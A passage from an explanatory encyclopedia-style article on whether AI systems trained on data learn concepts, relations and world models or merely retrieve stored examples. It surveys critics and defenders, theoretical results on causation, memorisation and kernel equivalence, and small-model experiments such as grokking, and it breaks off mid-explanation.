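# Whether AI trained on stored data can learn concepts, relationships and prediction, and how far it can be trusted with safety-critical decisions

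## The claim that AI systems only retrieve stored data, and the replies to it

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program learns to do a task from recorded examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most current AI systems use it, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the vision software in cars and the programs that read medical scans. Researchers disagree about what these systems learn from their examples. Critics say that they work like very large databases, returning whatever resembles their stored data and failing when a case is new. Others say that training produces concepts, relations and models of how things work, which the systems can apply to cases that nobody recorded. The answer matters wherever an error can kill, because no collection of examples covers every situation on a road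 or in a hospital.

### How training turns data into weights

Nearly all of these systems are built on neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence converted to numbers, enters the first of many layers. Each layer transforms the numbers and passes them on, and the last one produces the output, such as the breed of a dog in the photograph. The result for a given input depends on the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

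A training program, not a person, sets a language model's weights. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the process in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review of June 2026. The program feeds the network a stretch of text with the last word missing, and the network gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the words "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. The program compares this output with the word that actually came next, works out how much each weight contributed to the error using an algorithm called back-propagation, and changes the weights slightly so that the actual word becomes more probable. The usual measure of the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual word.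 If that word is "deserved" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61; if the network gave it 0.5, the error is 0.69. The program repeats these steps over an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and transcripts.

In later training, people choose the better of several answers, and the model's weights are adjusted to make similar answers more likely. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are trained on problems in mathematics and programming. An automatic checker marks their final answers, and training makes the outputs that ended in right answers more likely.

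A database keeps each record in a known place. A query returns the matching record exactly, or nothing if there is no match. In a neural network, each training sentence slightly changes many weights, and the next sentence changes many of the same ones, so no sentence has its own entry that an engineer could simply read out or delete. A network may still reproduce some passages word for word, but its design does not guarantee that it will. It produces fluent text whether or not a question matches anything in its training data.

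Some AI systems have a store of documents separate from the model's weights. Software searches the store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Adding a document can therefore change the answers at once without changing the weights. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) explains why a single search at the start often fails with reasoning models. These models work well with facts they already have but struggle when a problem requires outside ones, and their working can run to thousands of words over many steps. The paper proposes searching between the steps. Critics who say that AI only retrieves stored data are making a different claim, that a language model is still doing a kind of looking-up when it has no documents to consult.

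### A table and a procedure for multiplication

A program could multiply two-digit numbers by storing all 8,100 products (90 × 90) in a table. Given 47 × 86, it would look up 4,042. Another program could store only the products of single digits and the schoolbook rule for shifting, carrying and adding. It would calculate 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760, then add them to get 4,042. Both programs would score 100 per cent on any test of two-digit multiplication, but only the second could calculate 347 × 286 = 99,242. A table for three-digit numbers would need 810,000 entries, and each further digit would multiply that by a hundred. The second program could multiply longer numbers without storing any more products or rules.

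If the entry for 47 × 86 is deleted, the table program could be made to fill the gap by averaging the neighbouring entries. The average of 46 × 86 = 3,956 and 48 × 86 = 4,128 is 4,042, which is exactly right. This program can answer a question whose answer it never stored, but only if the question lies inside the table. It still has nothing to average for 347 × 286. Machine-learning researchers usually test a system on examples held back at random from the same collection as its training examples. A high score on such a test rules out a bare table, but not a table with clever gap-filling.

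Long multiplication also relies on stored items: a hundred single-digit products and a rule. Whether a network stores or computes its answers is therefore a poor question. It is more useful to ask three separate questions: what the weights hold, what the system can compute from that and over what range of cases, and how reliably it carries out the computation. A pupil who knows long multiplication but sometimes drops a carry has the rule and still gets wrong answers. People arguing about AI often switch between these three questions without saying so.

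### What would count as having learned something

A concept here means an internal category that a system applies correctly to new instances and uses in further inference. Correctly labelling a stop sign half hidden behind a branch, and then stopping the car, would be evidence that a system has the concept of a stop sign. If it still applied the label with the sign painted out of the picture and only the street corner left, that would be evidence against, because the label would depend on something that merely tends to accompany stop signs.

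A relation, such as "is the parent of", is a link that means the same thing whichever particular things it connects. A system that answers correctly about the families of kings and film stars may have stored those answers, so invented names make a better test. Told that Dorva is the parent of Melk and Melk is the parent of Tund, the system should conclude that Dorva is Tund's grandparent, and it should do the same with any other names. If its accuracy depends on how famous the family is, it has stored facts about particular families without learning the relation.

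Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and is now executive chairman of the company AMI Labs, gives an exact definition of "world model" in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation published by LeCun and Manyika (2026). He defines it as a function that predicts the state of the world at time t + 1 from its state at time t and an imagined action. Different histories can lead to the same state, which gives a way to test whether a system has a world model. If two cups are swapped and then swapped back, the same things can happen next as if nobody had touched them. A system with a world model should therefore make the same predictions after both histories, while one that only continues familiar-looking sequences may well make inconsistent predictions.

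The remaining two terms, distribution shift and brittleness, are easy to confuse. Distribution shift means that the cases a system handles in use differ from those in its training or testing, as when snow covers the lane markings. Establishing it requires comparing the two sets of cases, and so knowing what was in the training data. Brittleness is a property of the system itself, a sharp loss of performance after a small or irrelevant change. Testers look for it by changing something that should not matter and checking whether accuracy falls. Steady accuracy across many such changes is evidence against brittleness. Poor performance after a large shift does not prove brittleness, since people also drive worse in snow.

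### What the weights hold

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, gave the most careful version of the retrieval thesis. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) accepts that a language model is not a database and calls it an n-gram model "on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and Kambhampati estimates that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was roughly a 3,001-gram model. Such a model reconstructs text word by word, which he calls "approximate retrieval", and cannot guarantee that it will reproduce even what it has memorised. He attributes both its inventiveness and its fabrications to this way of generating text.

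Kambhampati found that the models lacked principled reasoning, by which he meant searching through possibilities with some way of establishing that the result is correct. He compared the problem of detecting such reasoning to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidates had to think, but later ones had studied the question bank, so their answers showed only that they had studied. More training does not settle the matter, because a model trained on planning problems may simply be learning to recall plans from memory. Kambhampati suggested testing this by changing the names of the objects and actions in a planning problem. Renaming leaves the logic unchanged and does not affect an ordinary planning program, but the problem no longer matches the stored text.

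Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects on different grounds. In 2020, she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has no access to meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together sequences of words from its training data by their likelihood of occurring together, with no reference to what they mean. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves, because people ordinarily talk to build a shared picture of the world and bring that habit to machine text. In her 2026 encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender still holds that claims about the capabilities of language models extrapolate from finite test sets and have no support without a theory of how the system produces its right answers. Her alternative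 hypothesis is that the system models the distribution of word forms and the testers mistake this for reasoning.

The demand for a theory is fair, and the averaging table above shows why a score alone is not enough. But Bender's argument about meaning rests on the kind of data the system was trained on, so hardly any behaviour of the system could count against it. The argument also doesn't settle whether a system looks up answers in a stored table or works them out with a procedure, since a program can correctly multiply numbers of any length without any notion of what people use numbers for.

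Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, replies that "autocomplete" describes an older technique. Early autocomplete programs stored tables of word sequences and their frequencies. Hinton argues that a neural network turns each word into a large set of features, learns how the features of some words affect the features of the next, and stores these interactions but no text. He thinks that understanding, in people as well, consists of something like this.

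Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, bases his argument on the task of predicting the next word. He gives the example of a detective novel that ends as the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict that name well, a reader has to have followed the plot. More generally, the next word depends on facts about the people and events that produce text, so training a system to predict it better across all kinds of text pushes the system to represent those facts. In a 2023 interview quoted in The Yale Review, Sutskever said that a network trained this way is "learning a world model", including people's hopes and motivations. The multiplication example gives the argument some support. The world's text contains multiplication problems of every length, which no finite table could hold, so a network that learned the procedure would predict the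 digits better than one that stored answers.

A network may not learn something just because learning it would improve its predictions. Training lowers the error gradually and stops well short of the lowest possible value. Shortcuts also lower the error, and one that works on nearly all the training text leaves little error to drive further learning. This makes the detective novel an awkward example, because a network may be able to make a fair guess at the murderer's name from how often each character appears or how such novels usually end.

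### What can be computed from them

LeCun accepts prediction as a way of learning. He spent at least ten years training systems to predict video, hoping they would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He shares this premise with Sutskever but disagrees with him about what the system should predict. A language model can assign a probability to each item in a finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to compute a useful distribution over all possible next frames of a video, and much of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. LeCun argues that the system should instead find an abstract representation that omits such detail, and make its predictions within that representation. The ideal gas law does this when it gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature without describing the motion of every molecule.

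LeCun's other complaint about computation concerns planning. With a world model, a system can specify the state it wants and search for a series of actions that leads there, even in a situation it has never encountered. LeCun and Manyika discuss systems in which a language model generates many candidate solutions and a separate network picks the best. LeCun accepts that this is search, but adds that such systems are no longer pure language models. His concession leaves open how far his objection applies once developers add other components to a model, so the date of his argument matters.

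LeCun restated the case at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. All the text on the internet amounts to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone. For a child awake eleven hours a day, that is roughly 1.7 million bytes a second. Anyone knows that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash, though nobody can predict each droplet. LeCun takes the absence of domestic robots, and of cars that can drive themselves everywhere, as proof that text does not teach this kind of knowledge. The byte count shows that text is not a uniquely large source of experience. It is weaker evidence of what text leaves out, and successive moments of vision mostly repeat each other, so equal numbers of bytes do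 not contain equal amounts of information.

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, reached a related conclusion through her work on safety. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) uses a distinction from cognitive science between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from the senses, and top-down reasoning, which fills the gaps from expectation and experience. A driver reasons top-down when snow covers a lane line and they infer where it runs. On her account, a vision algorithm has learned to associate certain arrangements of edges with a label, and it fails to assign that label when the edges change. She explains brittleness this way, defining it somewhat more broadly than above as a failure to generalise or adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions. Engineers tend to answer that they need more examples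 of the condition that caused the failure. Cummings doubted that they could ever finish collecting data, because every new sensor, and every new set of conditions for that sensor, requires more.

Cummings also ranked driving tasks by their uncertainty. Keeping within a lane takes skill, stopping at a sign takes a rule, and recognising a sign behind foliage takes knowledge. When several traffic signs contradict one another, the driver needs expertise, by which Cummings means judgement and intuition in a situation with many unknown variables. Machine learning does well at the skill-based tasks when the sensors work. The ranking helps explain why assigning a probability is not the same as making a judgement. A vision network can attach a probability to every label it might give, but the labels come from a list fixed beforehand, and in the most uncertain situations the list itself may be inadequate.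 Her article describes the systems of about 2020. She predicted that machine learning would be unable to make even simple alternative plans "at least for the foreseeable future", a forecast that can be checked against the later record of driverless cars.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued that performance on known tasks is the wrong measure of intelligence, because a designer can produce any amount of skill at a task with enough prior knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, relative to its prior knowledge and experience. Both of the multiplication programs, the procedure and the table, fail this standard because neither could learn division. Chollet built the ARC puzzles to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

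Critics have since had to account for reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before answering. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) agrees that models do better when they do this. It describes the training as compiling the checker's signal into the weights, and denies that the intermediate text shows users how the model reached its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Kambhampati placed the models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. His working hypothesis was that the intermediate text helps the model in the way that muttering to oneself can help jog one's memory. He said "We are in wondrous times" when asked about an OpenAI model's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem,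 which had been a famous open question in geometry.

That is a marked change from his position in 2024, when he saw no compelling reason to believe that language models reason at all. A model cannot have retrieved a complete solution that nobody had written, so the claim is now that the pieces, and the patterns for joining them, come from the training data. The same could be said of a child doing long multiplication. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons "like a human would" and that anyone can read the record of its reasoning. But OpenAI had released a summary, which two experts rewrote with the help of another of its models, so outsiders cannot check his description against the original text.

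### How reliably the system uses what it has

LeCun's remaining objection is that developers correct a language model by training it on experts' answers, but the possible questions are endless. Many belong to a long tail of kinds that are each rare but together common. On these, LeCun says, a system that had seemed brilliant can turn out to lack some very basic notion. Sutskever does not dispute this weakness. In autumn 2025, two years after his remarks about world models, he said that these models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. His earlier and later remarks are compatible, because a network might represent a good deal of the world but use that representation only some of the time.

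It is hard to tell whether a system lacks a procedure or applies it unreliably. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products. Suppose that a system has learned the method but gets each product wrong one time in a hundred, and that any error makes the final answer wrong. It will get about 96 per cent of two-digit problems right (0.99<sup>4</sup>), 91 per cent of three-digit ones and only 37 per cent of ten-digit ones (0.99<sup>100</sup>). A critic who saw only the last figure might conclude that the system had never learned to multiply. How accuracy falls is more informative than how far it falls, because a system that relied on a stored table of answers would fail abruptly on problems outside the table, while one with a faulty procedure would get gradually worse. Kambhampati uses the term "inference horizon" for the limit on how many steps a model's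 training enables it to complete, and thinks that newer models have mostly extended this limit without learning the underlying algorithm. Bubeck attributes the best-known failures on long problems to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete.

Mitchell takes neither side. *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026) records her saying in March 2026 that coping with novelty requires world models and analogy, and that she did not think language models had that capacity yet. In a June essay, she wrote that they might have internal models of some kind, but that their strange errors show these are unlike ours. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview from August, she called it creative to combine two unexpected areas of mathematics in a solution that works, as the unit distance result did. She would not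 say whether this was transfer to a new domain, because nobody outside the AI companies knows what is in the training data, and she does not know how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything".

Mitchell proposes borrowing psychology's distinction between performance and competence. A student who has memorised a textbook solution can perform without competence, which a slightly different problem will expose, while a student who freezes in an exam is competent but fails to perform. She also doubts that understanding is a single thing, because a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail oddly when someone asks about it. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst hid the questioner from view, the horse failed, because it had been reading people's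 faces.

In Mitchell's view, how much the mechanism matters depends on the use. Biologists use AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, even though nobody knows exactly which statistical associations make it work. Likewise, a mathematician can check a proof without caring how the machine found it. But a driverless car has to act before anyone can check its decision, and where no such check is available, a right answer reached for the wrong reason gives little assurance about the next case.

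## What theory says can be learned from recorded data

### Why data alone never fix the rule

A learner has no basis for predicting new cases from past ones unless it assumes something about how they are connected. Suppose three switches control a lamp, and a learner has seen whether the lamp is on for six of the eight possible settings. The lamp could be on or off at each of the other two, so four rules fit the data equally well. Whatever the learner predicts for those two settings, it will be right about both under one rule, about one under two rules and about neither under the fourth, so averaged across the four rules it does no better than random guessing.

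The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning from labelled examples in 1996, extends this to every learner. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that every learner scores exactly 50 per cent on unseen cases when averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems. To do better on some problems, a learner has to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others. This preference is called its inductive bias. For example, the table of two-digit products and the schoolbook procedure fit the same data, and a learner would arrive at the procedure only if it had a bias towards it.

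The No Free Lunch theorem covers all conceivable problems, most of which are pure noise. Wolpert's own formula in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) is more relevant to an actual system, because it relates performance to how well the learner's bias matches the problems it meets. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a single bias towards simple rules is enough for every problem that has structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks have a bias that suits it. This helps explain why networks work, but a bias that suits most problems can still pick the wrong rule for a particular one. For example, a network that recognises stop signs by the street corner around them may well have found a simpler rule than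 one based on the signs themselves. This is one reason researchers also train networks on simulated worlds whose laws they know, such as orbiting planets.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Two different worlds can produce identical records. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, sorts questions into three levels. The lowest level is association, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which sales records are enough to show. The second is intervention, which concerns what happens when someone changes something, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The highest level is counterfactual questions, which concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

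Suppose some of 1,000 patients take a pill. Let X be 1 if a patient takes the pill and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. In world A, a fair coin flip decides X, and Y equals X with probability 0.8, so the pill works. In world B, a hidden fair coin flip U decides whether each patient's illness is mild (1) or severe (0). Doctors give the pill only to patients with mild illness, so X equals U. Y equals U with probability 0.8, and the pill has no effect on recovery.

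| Expected number of patients | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill and recovered | 400 | 400 |
| Took the pill and did not recover | 100 | 100 |
| No pill, recovered | 100 | 100 |
| No pill, did not recover | 400 | 400 |
| Would recover if all 1,000 took the pill | 800 | 500 |

A system trained on the records of either world would predict an 80 per cent chance of recovery for patients who took the pill. That prediction would be right in both worlds as long as doctors kept prescribing as before. If a hospital then used the system to decide who should get the pill, patients would benefit in world A but not in world B. A million more records of the same kind would not show which world the hospital was in. A bias towards simplicity would not help either, since it favours world A, which has no hidden variable, even when world B is real. A randomised trial would distinguish the two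 worlds, because the experimenters would set X themselves.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general result, called the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every system of causes and effects, even complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without causal assumptions, there are no exceptions for the step from observation to intervention.

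Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose half the patients in a trial die, whether or not they take the pill. The pill may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The trial's figures would be the same either way, but a patient who took the pill and died would have died without it in the first case and lived in the second. An inquiry into a fatal error has to answer the same kind of question about whether the person would otherwise have lived.

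These theorems limit what can be inferred from observations alone, so they apply to an actual system only to the extent that it learned only from observations. A language model's training text includes reports of many experiments. If it includes the trial of the pill, the model can learn the effect of an intervention it never made. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as a procedure for determining whether the available data and assumptions are enough to answer a given question. The data may include randomised experiments, and text supplies the results of many of these, along with experts' assumptions. But text also contains correlations that writers mistook for causes, and it has no results for experiments that nobody has done. Only tests with altered causal questions can show how well models use this material.

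Models trained by acting intervene on their environment. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places learning from labelled examples at the level of association and multi-armed bandits, which are programs that repeatedly choose an option and learn from the reward, at the level of intervention. A reasoning model that writes code and gets a mark from an automatic checker also acts and observes the result, and in this way it learns the effects of changes to code. A driving program trained in a simulator learns the causal relationships in the simulator, which may differ from those on the road.

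### What good performance implies about an agent

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent, a system that chooses actions, must have learned if it still chooses well after its surroundings change. Their agent receives some observations and a description of the change, then makes one decision. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one.

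The proof derives what the agent knows from the points at which its decision switches. Suppose the agent has to guess Y in one of the two worlds above. Someone either sets Y to 0, with probability *p*, or sets X to 1, with probability 1 − *p*. In world A, Y is then 1 with probability 0.8(1 − *p*), so the best guess switches from 1 to 0 when *p* passes 0.375. In world B, the probability is 0.5(1 − *p*), so the best guess is 0 for any *p* above zero. Anyone who saw an optimal agent switch at 0.375 could calculate the 0.8 and rule out world B.

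Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems of this type, the choices of a zero-regret agent determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its score. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge the patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that judged those risks as well as the doctor would need to have learned the same causal relationships.

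The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under every local change to every relevant variable, including the hidden ones. Its decision must also leave its surroundings unaffected. This is reasonable for reading a scan but not for steering a car, although Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended. More importantly, the theorem describes what a robust agent would know but does not show that any training method produces one. Its most useful implication for actual systems is that if the training data fit worlds A and B equally well, no method can guarantee good decisions under all these changes without further assumptions.

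Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes in the surroundings with a variety of goals. Their world model is like LeCun's, except that it gives a probability for each possible next state. The agent receives goals with up to *n* steps, and on each one its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Imagine a robot that has to choose between two goals, one that counts as met if a sticky door opens at most *k* times in *n* attempts and one that counts as met if it opens more often. The value of *k* at which the robot switches from one goal to the other reveals its estimate of how often the door opens. If the true probability of some transition is *p*, the estimate recovered in this way is wrong by at most

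√[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a transition with a 50% probability and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.105 with 51-step goals and 0.033 with 501-step goals. The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If a transition happens once in a hundred attempts, the bound for 51-step goals allows an error of 0.021, about twice the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn such low-probability transitions, which can be fatal on a road or in a hospital.

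They also assume a finite, unchanging and fully visible world in which every state can be reached from every other, and this last condition rules out fatal accidents. A second theorem shows that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the first theorem's main condition. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

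Later work relaxed several of these conditions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average, lets it choose at random and extends the argument to partly hidden states, where the agent must have a memory that supports predictions. When the state is fully visible, the agent's choices reveal the effects of its actions but are not in general enough to answer counterfactual questions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reaches similar results. It also points out that the goals in the original proof only require the agent to judge which of two events is more likely if it moves at random, not to move intelligently around its world.

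An agent that is good at such bets has the probabilities almost by definition. It is less clear how closely ordinary tasks resemble the bets, and Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Nobody has shown that a deployed system meets the theorems' conditions, so they do not establish that any current AI has a world model. They do rule out an agent that succeeds at all long tasks in such a world with no information about how that world works.

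### Weights as a sum of training examples

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) presents a theorem in support of the retrieval thesis. Gradient descent is the usual way of training a network, by making small changes to its weights. A kernel machine is an older kind of program that keeps its training examples. It compares a new case with each example using a measure of similarity, called the kernel, and adds up the examples' contributions.

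The connection comes from following a single training step. Each example pushes the weights in the direction that reduces its own error. The push also changes the network's output for every other input, by an amount that depends on how similarly the two outputs respond to changes in the weights. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output for a new case *x*:

f(*x*) = *b* + Σ *a*<sub>i</sub> K(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>)

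Here *b* is the output before training, K is the similarity between *x* and training example *x*<sub>i</sub>, accumulated over training, and *a*<sub>i</sub> reflects the network's errors on that example during training. Domingos concluded that the weights are "a superposition of the training examples". He doubted that networks discover new representations, and he attributed their brittleness to the distance between a new case and the nearest examples.

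His proof assumes infinitely small training steps, but *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for steps of ordinary size, with one kernel machine per step. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to common training methods, with an error proportional to the step size. The theorem therefore applies to actual networks, and the dispute is over what it means.

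Domingos noted that the coefficients *a*<sub>i</sub> depend on the new case, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found this dependence hard to interpret. The measure of similarity also changes during training, which provably affects what a network can learn. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, studied problems where the answer depends on whether certain positions in a string of ones and zeros hold an odd or even number of ones. Gradient descent can train a network to solve these problems, but no method of manageable size with a fixed measure of similarity can solve them. They concluded that networks are not just "glorified" kernel methods.

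An even simpler case shows how little the formula implies about retrieval. A model with a single weight, *w*, multiplies its input by *w*. The weight starts at zero, and the model trains on one example, input 2 with answer 6, until *w* reaches 3. Ignoring a constant for the length of training, the similarity between the inputs 2 and *x* is 2*x*, and the example's coefficient is 1.5. For an input of 1,000, the formula gives 1.5 × 2,000 = 3,000. This calculation is a weighted comparison with one stored example, but it is also equivalent to multiplying the input by three, a rule that works for every number.

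Domingos's theorem holds for any network trained by gradient descent, including one that has learned long multiplication, so it cannot be evidence that a network works like a table. In their own experiments, Courtois and colleagues found that networks solved the simplest tasks perfectly, but when the task was to recover a shape from its boundary, they failed on shapes too different from those in training.

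### Whether new cases lie outside the data

Critics often say that networks only interpolate, as the averaging table did when it filled the gap at 47 × 86. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested this claim using an exact definition of interpolation. A network interpolates if the new case lies within the convex hull of its training data, and otherwise it extrapolates. On a flat surface, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

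When data have many dimensions, hardly any new points lie inside the hull of the training data. If points are spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions, a new point is likely to fall within the hull only if there are more than about 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d* training points. For 100 dimensions that is 11 trillion points, and even the tiny colour photographs in CIFAR, a standard test collection, have 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues also looked at the features that a trained network computes from images. With just 30 of the 512 features, on average no more than 14 per cent of the test images in any of three collections lay inside the hull.

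By this definition, successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time. This is easy to do, because a photograph with one pixel brighter than in any training image counts as outside the range of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues sensibly concluded that the definition is a poor guide to performance.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had looked in the wrong space. He compressed the 128 features in a network's last hidden layer to eight or even four numbers with almost no loss of accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in this smaller space. Images closer to the training examples were also more likely to get the right label, especially in the better networks. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points outside the hull appear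 to be inside. The link between closeness and accuracy does not depend on the hull, so it is better evidence that these small image classifiers relied on resemblance to their training data. This link does not show that larger networks trained on other tasks do the same.

### Why accuracy can require memorising

Vitaly Feldman proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that the most accurate learner may have to memorise the labels of some training examples. In his sense, a system has memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have if the example had been left out. A memorised label can also help the system classify new cases of the same kind.

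Suppose that a fifth of all cases belong to 200,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million. In a training set of a million cases, about 73,600 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and together they will make up 7.4 per cent of future cases. A learner that ignored single examples would have to guess on all of those future cases, while one that memorised the examples could recognise the next case of each kind. The learner cannot memorise only the useful examples because, as the survey *SoK* (2023) explains, a mislabelled example looks statistically the same during training as a good example of a rare kind. Feldman showed that memorisation becomes necessary for near-optimal accuracy when the frequencies of the kinds have a long enough tail.

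The proof concerns a simplified model of classification. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, cites supporting experiments on images and text but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical data. If it does, finding memorised examples in a network is not evidence that the network has only memorised. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further and argues that a system can handle new combinations of rare features it has memorised.

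Memory may also help a network find a rule. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, mixed invented tasks into the ordinary training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. In one task, 100 arbitrary words or word fragments had a hidden order, and the model had to learn from examples how any two compared. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing. The larger models learned the task from much rarer examples than the smaller ones could. They also did well on the held-back pairs, so they had learned the order as well as the examples.

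Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to interference. Between two examples of a rare task, the smaller models' weights kept changing to fit common text, which undid what the models had learned from the last example. Larger models retained enough of it to learn more from the next one. When the researchers left longer gaps between batches of examples but kept the total number the same, the models learned the task less well.

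For a simplified network, there is also a proof of which features survive training. A feature's value is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's importance within that task, and a network with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* most valuable. More training on the same mixture of data will not add the others. Experiments suggest that something similar happens in actual language models, at least up to 4 billion weights.

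A system can therefore fail on a rare kind of case even when the training data included examples of it and the network could represent the rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a rare task may be more efficient than enlarging the model. This partly supports the engineers who, in Cummings's account, respond to each failure by asking for more data, but adding examples helps only with the kinds of case that someone has thought to collect.

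## Experiments with small models trained on fully known worlds

Researchers cannot tell from theory alone which of the many possible rules a network will find, but they can check directly if they build the world that the data come from. They choose the rules of a game or a kind of arithmetic, generate examples, train a small network on some of them and look for the rules in its answers and weights. They know every training example, so they can be certain which test cases are new. They also know what a correct internal model would look like, which nobody knows for a model trained on internet text.

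### Addition on a circle

On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine is two. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and the same idea works with any number of hours. The full table of sums is finite, so researchers can train a network on part of it and test the network on the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, did this for several operations with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had about 400,000 weights. Every number was a separate, meaningless symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of getting the other half right until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues named this late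 generalisation "grokking". It did not happen for every operation. With x³ + xy² + y, networks memorised as much as 95 per cent of the table and still failed on the rest.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network of this kind had learned. They trained a single-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 10,000 passes through this training set, it also got nearly all the remaining sums right.

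The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. It does this on five circles at once, and the numbers are in a different order around each. To choose an answer to *a* + *b*, it gives every candidate *c* a score of roughly

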